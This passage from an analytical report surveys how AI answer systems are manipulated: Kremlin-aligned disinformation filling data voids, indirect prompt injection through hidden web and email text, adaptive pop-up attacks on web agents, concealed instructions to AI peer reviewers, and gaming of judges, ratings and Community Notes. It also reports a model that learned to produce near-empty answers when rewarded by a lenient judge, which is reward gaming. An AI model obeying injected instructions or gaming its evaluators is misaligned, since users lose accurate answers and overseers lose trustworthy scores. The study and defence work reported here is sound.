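*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages, using neutral, slanted and openly hostile questions. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* describes a new test that NewsGuard ran in January 2026. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises the results of a July study in which the think tank Demos examined claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The most recent audit, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage.

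| Audit | What the questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | The war in Ukraine | 18% of answers cited sources tied to the Russian state (11% for neutral questions, 24% for hostile ones) |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Five false claims from Pravda | Chatbots repeated them as true in half of cases |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by a sanctioned Russian group | Of 3,000 answers, about one in six backed the claims, 31% used them without naming their origin and 52% rebutted them |
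| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Subjects chosen as data voids | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) of 128 answers each repeated contested or false claims |

The 70% is close to a conditional rate, like the 38% to 51% in the Cornell study, because the auditors began with subjects on which Kremlin-aligned sites had little competition. It also includes contested claims as well as false ones, so the column of results does not show a trend from 5% to 70%. In its web summary, the organisation says more mildly that the models repeated such narratives "on occasion". The result does show that at least these two newer models had not learned to discount a source merely because it was the only one.

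A small test of Microsoft's Copilot also suggests this. Journalists asked it whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian aviation school, which was a false story. Pplware reports that Copilot answered correctly in English and French but incorrectly in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. The pages available in each language differed, but the model may also reason less well in smaller languages, so the test can't isolate the void as the cause.

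Direct links to Pravda remain uncommon in ordinary use. Maristany de las Casas found two in the 300 answers, and the German broadcaster NDR got the network as a source in 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Counting links understates the network's influence, however, because other sites repost Pravda stories and nearly a third of the answers in the Demos study repeated claims without naming a source.

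The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that LLMs give users in the EU at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. It multiplies survey figures on news use by Ukraine's share of web searches, the typical number of answers per visit and the share of answers that show Russian influence, so an error in any factor affects the total. Web traffic is a more direct measure, though it covers only people who click a link in an answer. 24 Kanal's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports at least 300,000 visits from chatbots to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin Russian sites in the last quarter of 2025. These visits were a tiny part of the largest sites' traffic.

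### An honest firm that writes to be cited

Suppose a small firm makes a water filter that works as well as its rivals' and costs less. Its owner reads that AI search favours clear pages with figures and references, so she rewrites the firm's website that way. The news-answer service then starts recommending the filter to people in rented flats.

She set out to change the service's answers, just as the peptide sellers did. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. Under the definition used so far, the test is whether the operator would reject the output. An operator that wants accurate, well-supported recommendations has no reason to reject this one, so the owner has not attacked anything. Intention can't be the test, because a health agency that rewrites its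 vaccine pages for AI search also intends to change the answers.

Planting false support numbers is clearly an attack. The peptide sellers are a harder case because some of what they post may be true, but they disguise who is speaking. If a seller writes ten posts praising a product and poses as ten customers, a model that finds them appears to have ten independent pieces of evidence but has only one. An operator who knew this would reject the answer even if the product turned out to be good. Disguising the source is therefore enough to make optimisation an attack, whether or not the claim is true.

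The owner runs into a problem if she also publishes a ranking of the best water filters with her own at the top. Visitors to her site will allow for bias because the page carries the firm's name. But if the service then writes "the best filter for a flat is this one" without saying who ranked the filters, its readers can't do the same. The operator would probably reject that answer, and under the definition the firm has attacked the service, even though the page would count as ordinary advertising anywhere else.

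That verdict seems harsh, since the service caused the damage by leaving out the manufacturer's name. It could have written that the manufacturer ranks its own filter first, which would have been true and useful. The definition is still right to count the case, because a less scrupulous owner might publish such rankings knowing that the name tends to be left out. But an operator who wants firms to follow the rule has to publish it, as search engines do with their rules on spam. The operator also has to handle cases in which only the manufacturer has tested the filter. The firm's page is then the only evidence, and the service should say so in its answer.

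## Prompt injection: text that a model obeys instead of reading

A prompt injection works only if the model treats it as an instruction, whereas a planted claim can fool a person as well as a model. NIST's (2025) taxonomy sorts prompt injections by who supplies the text. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the operator's. In an indirect injection, a third party puts instructions into something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the person harmed.

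A reader who tells the news-answer service to drop its rules and print its confidential instructions is attempting a direct injection. The operator knows which account sent the message and can close that account. After an indirect injection, the logs show only the account of an innocent reader.

### One page among three

Suppose a reader asks what the council decided about repairing the Harbour Road bridge. The search component returns a newspaper report, the council's minutes and a page by the contractor who will do the work. The contractor has added a line to its page, in white letters on a white background, instructing AI systems to leave out the cost. Visitors don't see the line, but the program that extracts the page's text ignores colour, so the model receives it with the rest of the text.

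The injected line may cause the model to report that the council voted seven to four to repair the bridge but leave out the cost of £2 million, twice the original estimate, which it would otherwise have included. The answer is true, and nothing in it alerts the reader to the omission. NIST's taxonomy lists suppressed sources, wrong summaries and answers chosen by the attacker among the effects that researchers have produced this way.

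The contractor didn't need to publish anything false or outrank the other two pages, because an instruction that the model follows can change how it uses all the evidence, including pages the attacker can't edit. A planted claim would have been only one piece of evidence among several, and the newspaper could still have contradicted it.

### Why the model can mistake a page for an order

The service joins the operator's instructions s, the reader's question u and the retrieved pages d into one sequence of tokens. The model then repeatedly calculates

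P(next token | s, u, d, the answer so far).

Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model processes them with the same weights as the rest. Any token in the page d can affect the result, which is necessary for the answer to draw on the page. Because instructions have no separate channel, NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

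Training the model to ignore every imperative in d wouldn't solve the problem, because users often want the instructions in a document, such as the steps of a recipe. Someone who asks how to renew a passport wants the steps on the government's page, and someone who asks an agent (a model that can act as well as write) to fill in the form wants it to follow those steps.

Developers therefore train the model to rank its instructions, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. Training rewards answers that follow the operator over the user, and the user over a document. This makes the model less likely to follow the contractor's line but doesn't rule it out. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a post on the software company's research blog, reports improvements of 10% to 63% from this training, depending on the test. The trained model succeeded about 95% of the time on its best test and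 72% on some others. Leading models of 2026 resist far more attacks. The post also objects that the developer fixes the ranking during training, whereas only the designer of an application knows that the council's minutes deserve more trust than the contractor's site.

A newer technique called ASIDE lets the application mark which text is data. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, e. If the application has marked the token as data, ASIDE replaces e with Re, where R is a fixed rotation that changes the direction of the list but not its length. The word "omit" on a web page therefore gives the model a different input from the same word in the operator's instructions. An attacker can't undo the rotation by rewording the page, because the application assigns it according to where the text came from. The model still needs some extra training to learn what the difference implies,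 so ASIDE makes the ranking easier to learn but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

### How the harm grows with access

If the news-answer service can only write text, a successful injection produces a slanted answer or a link to a fake bank login page. If the model can also fetch web addresses it chooses, it can leak information, because an address can contain part of the conversation and the site's owner receives every request.

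The attack is much more serious when the model has access to private accounts. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, since they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. NIST adds that the hidden instructions could make the agent send copies of the email to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm.

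Red Hat describes a rule of thumb, proposed by Tim Kellogg, for limiting the damage from prompt injection. No agent should have all three of these abilities: reading untrusted input, reaching sensitive systems, and changing things or sending data out. The news-answer service easily meets this rule, but an assistant that reads and answers email necessarily has all three abilities, and anyone can send it untrusted input by emailing the user. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid such an assistant, while a looser version would require the user to approve each message before it is sent.

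### Flaws in products people were using

In 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents and email, had a flaw known as EchoLeak. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) notes that EchoLeak showed an indirect injection could extract data without any action by the user. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, which establishes that it existed but not that anyone used it to steal data.

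In October 2025 the browser maker Brave described a weakness in Comet, a rival browser with a built-in AI agent. Comet's model could follow instructions in a screenshot even when the text was too faint for a person to notice. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites this alongside a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits, which hid instructions that appear only when a system shrinks an image. Many systems shrink images before a model processes them. Each pixel of the smaller image combines several from the larger one, so the user and the model can see different things.

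Both findings come from demonstrations by researchers. Real thefts would be hard to count because an agent can carry out the attacker's instruction and still give the user a normal final answer. The only trace may be one step in a long log that few people read.

### Web agents and harmless-looking pop-ups

Most tests of injection use text that openly states what the attacker wants. For their November 2026 benchmark, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues at the University of Utah built pop-ups that look like everyday notices, such as a request to sign in again. The button leads to a harmful destination that doesn't appear on the screen. A person could fall for the same pop-up, so the attack is close to phishing.

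The researchers placed the pop-ups on local copies of ten websites, including Amazon and the BBC, and gave an agent an ordinary task on each, such as finding the cheapest television of a certain size. They combined six pop-ups with three outcomes: a download, a false login page and a request for permissions. That made 180 pages for each of two agents, both running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The screenshot agent receives only a picture of the page, while the browser agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful step before a defence stopped it.

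The fixed attack used the same pop-ups against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model was told how the defence worked but not given its weights, and it rewrote the pop-up and changed its background for up to ten rounds. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against five of the defences.

| Defence | Browser agent: fixed, adaptive | Screenshot agent: fixed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
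| None | 89.3%, not tested | 92.0%, not tested |
| Warning in the agent's instructions (WASP) | 93.7%, 97.4% | 97.2%, 98.7% |
| Examples of cautious behaviour (ICD) | 90.9%, 95.2% | 36.9%, 69.8% |
| Trained detector of malicious pages (WARD-2B) | 87.0%, 92.0% | 91.5%, 96.1% |
| Detector that analyses the screenshot (SnapGuard) | 15.9%, 80.6% | 24.3%, 78.3% |
| Check of each action against the user's task (DeAction) | 70.4%, 74.1% | 60.9%, 88.3% |

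Across all the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded 92% of the time on both agents. The fixed attack already averaged 81% against the browser agent and 78% against the screenshot agent, so adaptation accounts for only part of that figure. Most of the defences did almost nothing even against the fixed attack, although several had cut the success rate to nearly zero for an older attack with its harmful purpose written in the pop-up.

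SnapGuard weakened the most when attackers adapted. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which the plain borders around the test pages happened to trigger. Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker could choose a different background.

Pop-ups developed against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on agents using two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, succeeding 84% to 95% of the time depending on the model and the kind of agent. But all three models are small, and the researchers did not test the leading commercial models, whose developers train them to resist injection.

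### What developers publish

The collected attacks in Anthropic's September 2026 tests came from public contests run by Gray Swan. They cover 37 scenarios in which success would cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The table gives the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
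|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, but the test conditions probably didn't favour its models. Gray Swan tested them without their special protections against injection, while rivals' public versions may have had some. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it controlled a screen, with a rate of 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero with other tools.

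According to Cross, OpenAI's October 2026 robustness scores for GPT-6 Sol, where higher is better, were 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded. The gap makes sense because the model can learn to rank users below the operator in every conversation, but it has to use the content of web pages to do its job. The 2.87% can't be compared with Anthropic's numbers. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI had used only one setting, and attacks it already knew, to test an earlier model, GPT-5.5.

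The most striking published result, a zero, comes from July 2026, when Anthropic tested its models as browser agents in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. It ran the tests with and without auto mode, which scans incoming content for injections and blocks dangerous actions.

| Model (with extended thinking) | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | Scenarios with a success, model alone | Attempts that succeeded, with auto mode |
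|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from the last column. The added layers provided much of the protection, since Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode, although attacks succeeded in more than half the scenarios when it ran alone. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. The September version of the test reused attacks made against an older model, so it didn't measure how well the layers stop an attacker who revises attacks to get past them.

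In Anthropic's coding tests, scanning incoming content cut the weaker attacking program's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% of attempts to 2.05%, but in 18 of the 40 scenarios, at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reported.

Newer models aren't always more resistant. The browser figure for Mythos 5 was 29.7%, while VentureBeat gives 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for reporting the decline in resistance beneath a reassuring headline. Resistance to third parties is also separate from resistance to a malicious user. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but in agent tests it refused users' malicious requests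 less often than any other model compared.

### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Training and detectors both try to stop a model from following injected text. Another approach assumes that some injections will succeed and limits what they can do. A planning model receives only trusted input (the operator's instructions and the user's request) and decides what steps to take. A reading model receives the untrusted page but has no tools, so it can't send, delete or fetch anything. It returns a type of value the designer approved in advance, such as a date or a choice from a list, and an ordinary program rejects anything else.

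Suppose a reader asks the news-answer service to find out when the Harbour Road bridge reopens and to put the date in their calendar. The planning model outputs three steps: search, obtain a date and create a calendar entry. The reading model processes the page and returns 14 June. The program checks that this is a date and adds it to the calendar. If the page contains an instruction to forward the reader's messages, the reading model may follow it, but it can return only a date.

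The type of the value limits the attacker's influence. A field with N possible values conveys at most log₂ N bits: one for a yes or no, and about 8.5 for a date within a year. Free text has no practical limit and could contain a new instruction for the next model, so the designer has to keep it away from any model that can act. Red Hat, which calls the design type-directed privilege separation, reports that it drastically reduces injection in benchmarks and eliminates some forms of it. However, designers must build the design separately for each application, and agents sometimes fail at tasks because the typed values leave out context they needed.

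The design doesn't check whether the date is correct, so if the page gives the wrong one, the calendar will too, even if every component works as intended. An attacker can also control an action when the user lets the page supply one of its details. For example, if the user asks the service to write to the press officer named on a page, whoever edits the page chooses the recipient, and the address passes the type check.

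Summaries are harder still, because they are free text. The service can show the reading model's summary to the reader without letting the planning model see it. This protects the reader's messages, but the summary still omits the cost of the bridge. Using a separate reading model for each page would help, since the contractor's line could no longer affect how the service summarises the newspaper report. But some model must still combine the three summaries, and the contractor has influenced one of them. This design would therefore help an email assistant much more than a service whose main product is the summary.

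### A historian who asks for credit

Suppose a local historian has written the only good account of a flood in 1887. At the foot of the page, she adds a polite request that AI systems using the account credit her by name. The news-answer service uses the account and credits her. It isn't obvious whether this counts as a prompt injection.

The wording of a notice doesn't show whether it is an attack. Her line resembles the citation notices that libraries and journals have printed for decades, and the Utah pop-ups were just as polite. Zhang and colleagues at Utah retrained the WARD-2B detector on their attack pages, and it then stopped all the fixed attacks. But when they replaced the pop-ups with legitimate notices, it flagged 76.7% of them for the browser agent and 38.9% for the screenshot agent. The original detector had flagged 1.1%. The retrained detector had apparently learned what notices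 look like, but little about which ones were dangerous.

Her intentions don't settle it either, just as the filter firm's didn't. A charity that tells AI systems to add its helpline to every answer may mean well, but neither the operator nor the reader has agreed to that.

It is better to go by what the user and the operator authorised. The reader asked about the flood, and the operator wants the service to name its sources, so the service should credit the historian whether or not she asks. Her line only supplies the name she prefers. The service has used a line as information if it should still do the same thing with the request removed from the page and the facts kept. Crediting the historian passes this test, but leaving out the contractor's cost fails it. Describing the historian as the region's leading one because she asked would fail too.

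The result of the test is worse if the user has asked for one sentence, without sources, to be read aloud. A model that then adds her name because of her notice has followed a stranger's wishes over the user's, which is a prompt injection even though it hardly harms anyone and she did nothing wrong by asking.

Applying the test automatically is difficult because users rarely spell out what they authorise. DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task, was the best defence for the browser agent under adaptive attack. But it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, half of which contained nothing more unusual than a cookie banner. Dismissing the banner isn't part of finding a cheap television, though almost every user would want the agent to do it. Operators can settle the common cases in advance. For example, if the news-answer service always names the author of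 an account it relies on, unless the reader asks it not to, the historian gets credit without the model having to determine whether to follow her instruction.

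## Gaming systems that score and rank

The news-answer service uses an LLM judge to grade articles and puts those with the highest grades on its front page. An author who wants a higher grade could hide an instruction to the judge in the article, which would be a prompt injection, or write in a style that the judge tends to reward. Gaming the system means raising an item's score or rank without improving the quality that the operator wants the score to measure, so both methods count if the article is no better than before.

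Gaming harms other people more directly than evasion does. A front page has a fixed number of slots, so an author who games the ranking to get onto it pushes another author off, while a comment that slips past a filter takes nobody else's place.

### Why a score invites gaming

The operator wants good reporting, but judging it properly takes hours, so the operator ranks articles by something cheaper to measure. Suppose the judge's grade works out as

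s = 0.6q + 0.4p,

where q is the quality of the reporting and p the polish of the prose, both out of 10. Careful reporters also tend to write well, so at first the grade ranks articles much as a good editor would. Then authors learn that the grade decides who gets the front page. If one more point of q takes ten hours of reporting and one more point of p takes six minutes with a language model, an hour of reporting adds 0.06 to the grade. An hour of polishing adds 4, until p reaches its maximum. Once most authors polish, p reveals almost nothing about who reported carefully, yet it still makes up 40% of the weight.

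The formula may have summarized past articles accurately, but it fails because people respond to it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. There are signs of this in science. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, cites an estimate by Knight that the link between a paper's acceptance and its later citations has weakened since ChatGPT appeared. The estimate is based on 18,787 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Knight suggests that reviewers now have less time for each paper, and that good prose has become so easy to produce that it is no longer a useful sign of good work.

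### Attacks on LLM judges

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works on LLM judges and reviewed 45. An author normally controls only one of the texts that a judge receives, but can use prompt injection to make words in that text act as if they were part of the operator's instructions.

The widest comparison in the survey is RobustJudge, a 2025 framework that tests 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 models. One attack, which combined several crude tricks in a single text, succeeded every time against three small open models and about 70% of the time against GPT-4o. Judges of translations were much easier to fool than judges of mathematics, probably because the correctness of a mathematical answer doesn't depend on its presentation. Of the two most effective defences, splitting the text into tokens in an unusual way disrupted attacks but made the judge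 worse on honest texts, and using another language model to detect attacks was expensive. Known attacks failed against PAI-Judge, a commercial product from Alibaba, but a combination of two techniques raised its average sub-scores from about 1.5 to over 6.

Changing only the instruction template shifted the judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A success rate published for a given model is therefore of little use to operators who word the instructions differently, and operators who change a template need to test the judge again.

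Anyone who can edit the criteria can do more damage than an author can. Ding and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, searched for small changes to the criteria that barely changed a judge's results on a standard test. In the areas they targeted, the judge's accuracy fell by up to 9.5% when rating helpfulness and 27.9% when rating harmlessness. Independent evaluators gave the altered criteria higher marks than the originals, so a routine review would probably have approved them.

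Judges can also reward an answer with nothing in it. Zhao and colleagues found that models asked to check answers accepted certain responses up to 80% of the time even though they made no attempt at the question. The models tended to solve the question themselves instead of reading the answer, and larger models did so more. When the researchers used such a judge to reward another model during training, that model learned on its own to produce near-empty answers. A judge trained on empty answers labelled as wrong almost never accepted them.

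Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Some newer models follow planted instructions much less often, but others are still easy to manipulate. The comparison of scoring methods should stay relevant for longer. According to the survey, Raina and colleagues found that judges that grade one text at a time are easier to fool than judges that compare two. A planted phrase that pushes a judge towards "the first text" helps only when the attacker's text comes first, whereas a phrase that pushes towards a high grade doesn't depend on the order.

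### Instructions to reviewers, concealed in papers

Scientific peer review is the best-documented case of gaming an LLM judge. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, an audit by Lin in July 2025 identified 18 arXiv preprints that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, often in white or microscopic text. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 17 such preprints, by authors from 14 institutions that included Waseda and Peking universities. These counts show that authors tried the method, but not that it got any paper a better review.

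In response, ICLR's 2026 policy classifies concealed instructions to language models as research misconduct. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, rejects without review any paper that contains them.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from May 2026, measured the effect of these concealed instructions. Twelve models reviewed each of 898 papers from three past conferences, with and without one concealed instruction. A doctored font showed human readers a harmless notice, while the program that extracted the text passed the instruction to the model. Among papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, the benchmark counted how many scored 8 or more with it. The table gives results for six of the models on papers from ICLR 2025.

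| Model | Papers scored below 8 without the instruction | Share of those raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.8% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 0.4% |

The last column doesn't show how lenient some of the models already were. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 8 or more to about 86% of the papers without any attack, so its 65.3% is a share of the remaining 14%, or only about 9% of all papers. Llama's 37.5% is based on about eight papers. On average, GPT-5.4 scored these papers 0.54 points lower than the human reviewers had, while Llama scored them 1.81 points higher, so an author would have little need to attack Llama.

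Newer models were not reliably harder to manipulate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the newest model in the benchmark and among the easiest to manipulate. Results also depended on which papers were scored. The same instruction raised 94.1% of GPT-4o-mini's low scores on papers from NeurIPS 2022, compared with 25.8% in this benchmark. Li and colleagues tested no defences.

### Raising a score by rewriting alone

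Conferences can ban hidden instructions, and developers can train models to ignore them, but neither measure applies to an author who changes only how a paper is written.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, drew 60 papers at random from the submissions to ICLR 2026 and had AI reviewers score them. They then gave a language model each paper with its review and asked it to rewrite the whole paper once, which cost about $0.25. Nobody checked the result. Across the 24 combinations of four versions of the request, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

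That figure doesn't isolate the effect of presentation, because one of the four requests told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, and nothing stopped the model from altering the science. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, a study of more than 500 recent preprints, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a program to revise papers without changing the science. The program could rewrite sections such as the abstract, introduction and discussion, and could rephrase the methods without changing any facts, but it could not alter the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. In each of up to eight rounds, it used the AI reviews to plan a revision, obtained new reviews and kept the new version only if those reviews were more favourable. A paper counted as a success if its score rose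 by at least one point out of ten.

| Reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain was 1.21 points. The researchers also compared their program with simpler methods on a subset of the papers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, the full program gained 1.53 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary revising agent not designed to game the reviewer and 0.33 for a single rewrite in the style of Baumann and colleagues. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were 1.02, 0.55 and 0.25. The ordinary agent therefore achieved more than half of the full program's gain by revising repeatedly in response to reviews, as conscientious authors do. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the program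 kept whichever version happened to get the better reviews.

Changing how a paper explained its importance and its relation to earlier work helped more than polishing sentences or tables. Reviewers praised a paper's strengths more in 86.1% of rounds, but their criticisms became harsher in 31.6%. In one example, the reviewer had objected that the method had been tested on only two datasets. After the revised paper described the same datasets as complementary, the reviewer listed them as a strength, and the score rose from 3 to 6. Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments usually levelled off between 5.0 and 5.5.

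These gains matter more because AI reviewers don't seem to notice when an argument breaks. Wang, Li and colleagues describe a test in which Dycke and Gurevych made 391 edits to accepted papers that removed the support for a scientific claim, and 540 edits that did not. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The reviewers also responded to irrelevant wording changes, so their scores partly reflect something other than soundness.

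A model that resists concealed instructions can still be influenced by rewriting. GPT-5.4 almost never raised a paper's score to 8 because of a concealed instruction, but it was one of the reviewers in Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment, where every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered.

Gaming an AI review doesn't yet decide whether a conference accepts a paper. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers an official AI review in its 2026 cycle, but the reviews included no score or recommendation. An attack is more likely to affect acceptance through human reviewers who privately use a model. Russo Latona and colleagues estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Papers that received such a review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than comparable papers that didn't.

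### False star ratings

Many rankings rely on people's ratings instead of a model's grade. If an item has n ratings with an average of A, and somebody adds k false ratings of five stars, the new average is

(nA + 5k) / (n + k).

Ten false five-star ratings raise an average of 3.0 to (120 + 50) / 50 = 3.4 when 40 ratings already exist, and to (12 + 50) / 14, or about 4.4, when only 4 exist. New products, small restaurants and obscure articles are therefore the easiest to promote, and readers also have the least other information about them.

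One common remedy is to start every item with some imaginary average ratings. With 20 imaginary ratings of 3.0, the ten false ratings would lift the item with 4 real ratings only to 3.6. But an excellent new item with ten honest five-star ratings would reach only 3.7, so the remedy also slows the rise of new items with honest ratings.

### A formula that rewards agreement between opponents

Community Notes is the system that the social network X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts. Contributors write notes and rate other people's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta uses the same core algorithm, which Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, analyse. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

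r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to approve, i_u is how generous this rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, f_n is the note's slant, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms. The algorithm picks the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. X generally shows a note only if i_n is above 0.40.

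A simplified example ignores the penalty and gives two opposed camps viewpoints of +1 and −1, with μ + i_u equal to 0.2 for everyone. Ninety people in the +1 camp rate a note 1 and ten in the −1 camp rate it 0, so its average rating is 0.9. The formula requires 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0, so i_n is 0.3 and f_n is 0.5. This i_n is too low for X to show the note, and another 9,000 approving votes from the +1 camp would not change it. If both camps rate the note 1, i_n is 0.8 and X shows the note.

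A group that wants to get a note accepted therefore needs accounts that seem to disagree with one another. The algorithm infers each account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so the group can give its accounts different rating histories and have them all approve the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated this using X's public data, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They gave 100 invented accounts 100 ratings each. The accounts' inferred viewpoints were spread between −0.4 and 0.4, which covers most of the range of real users.

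The researchers then estimated how many well-placed ratings each note would need for its score to pass 0.40. Among notes with scores below the median, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten ratings.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. If ratings are plotted against the raters' viewpoints, the score, i_n, is the height of the fitted line at viewpoint zero, and f_n is the line's slope. A low rating from the far end of the camp that likes the note flattens the line, which can raise it at viewpoint zero. A defence that looks only for accounts approving the same note would miss such ratings.

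The 10.7% applies to the core formula and a fixed set of ratings. The live system also checks for groups of accounts that rate together and waits for more ratings before settling a note's status. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but have a stake in its reputation. They report that X has since added more protections.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source Community Notes code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. Even with honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in every condition that copied the real pattern of ratings. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it left 1.3% unpublished, so a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the problem.

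The researchers then added bad raters, who rated poor notes honestly but voted down good ones. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its final decisions, which worked while bad raters were rare. Once bad raters made up about 12% of all raters, they began to determine those decisions, and the algorithm published no helpful notes. When bad raters targeted only helpful notes with a particular slant, between 5% and 20% of raters were enough to suppress those notes.

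In this simulation, 12% is about 1,300 accounts, so disabling the whole system takes far more effort than promoting one vulnerable note. But suppression is harder to notice, because only 8.3% of the notes submitted to X up to January 2025 were published, and a good note that bad raters have voted down looks like the many others that never got enough ratings.

### From votes to AI summaries

Votes also affect what language models pass on. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, the site's AI search. They wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts from August 2025 to July 2026 in 20 advice communities on subjects such as money, health and law. They put each question to the system three times and used a collection of 14.68 million comments to compare those it used with others in the same threads.

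The system strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and replied directly to the original post. It was also more likely to draw on formal, directive language than on accounts of personal experience, and the finished answer used even less first-person language. A reader may therefore see one person's popular opinion presented as general advice.

This gives buyers of false votes a second audience. In the Cornell experiment described earlier, the planted comments reached research agents because a search returned the page they were on. Within a thread, votes could affect which comment the model quotes. Experiments that Goyal and colleagues cite show that early votes influence later ones, so a few false votes soon after posting might attract genuine ones.

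Nobody in this audit bought votes, though, and prominent comments may simply be better, so the findings show a possible way to attack the system but don't measure the effect of an attack. The system's answers to the same question also differed from run to run, mainly because it retrieved different threads, and a promoted comment has no effect when its thread isn't retrieved.

### Several judges, human checks and penalties

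An operator can have several models judge each item and use the majority verdict. If an attack fools each of seven judges 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, it fools a majority about 13% of the time. But if it fools each judge 60% of the time, it fools a majority about 71% of the time, so a panel of judges that are each fooled more than half the time is easier to fool than a single one.

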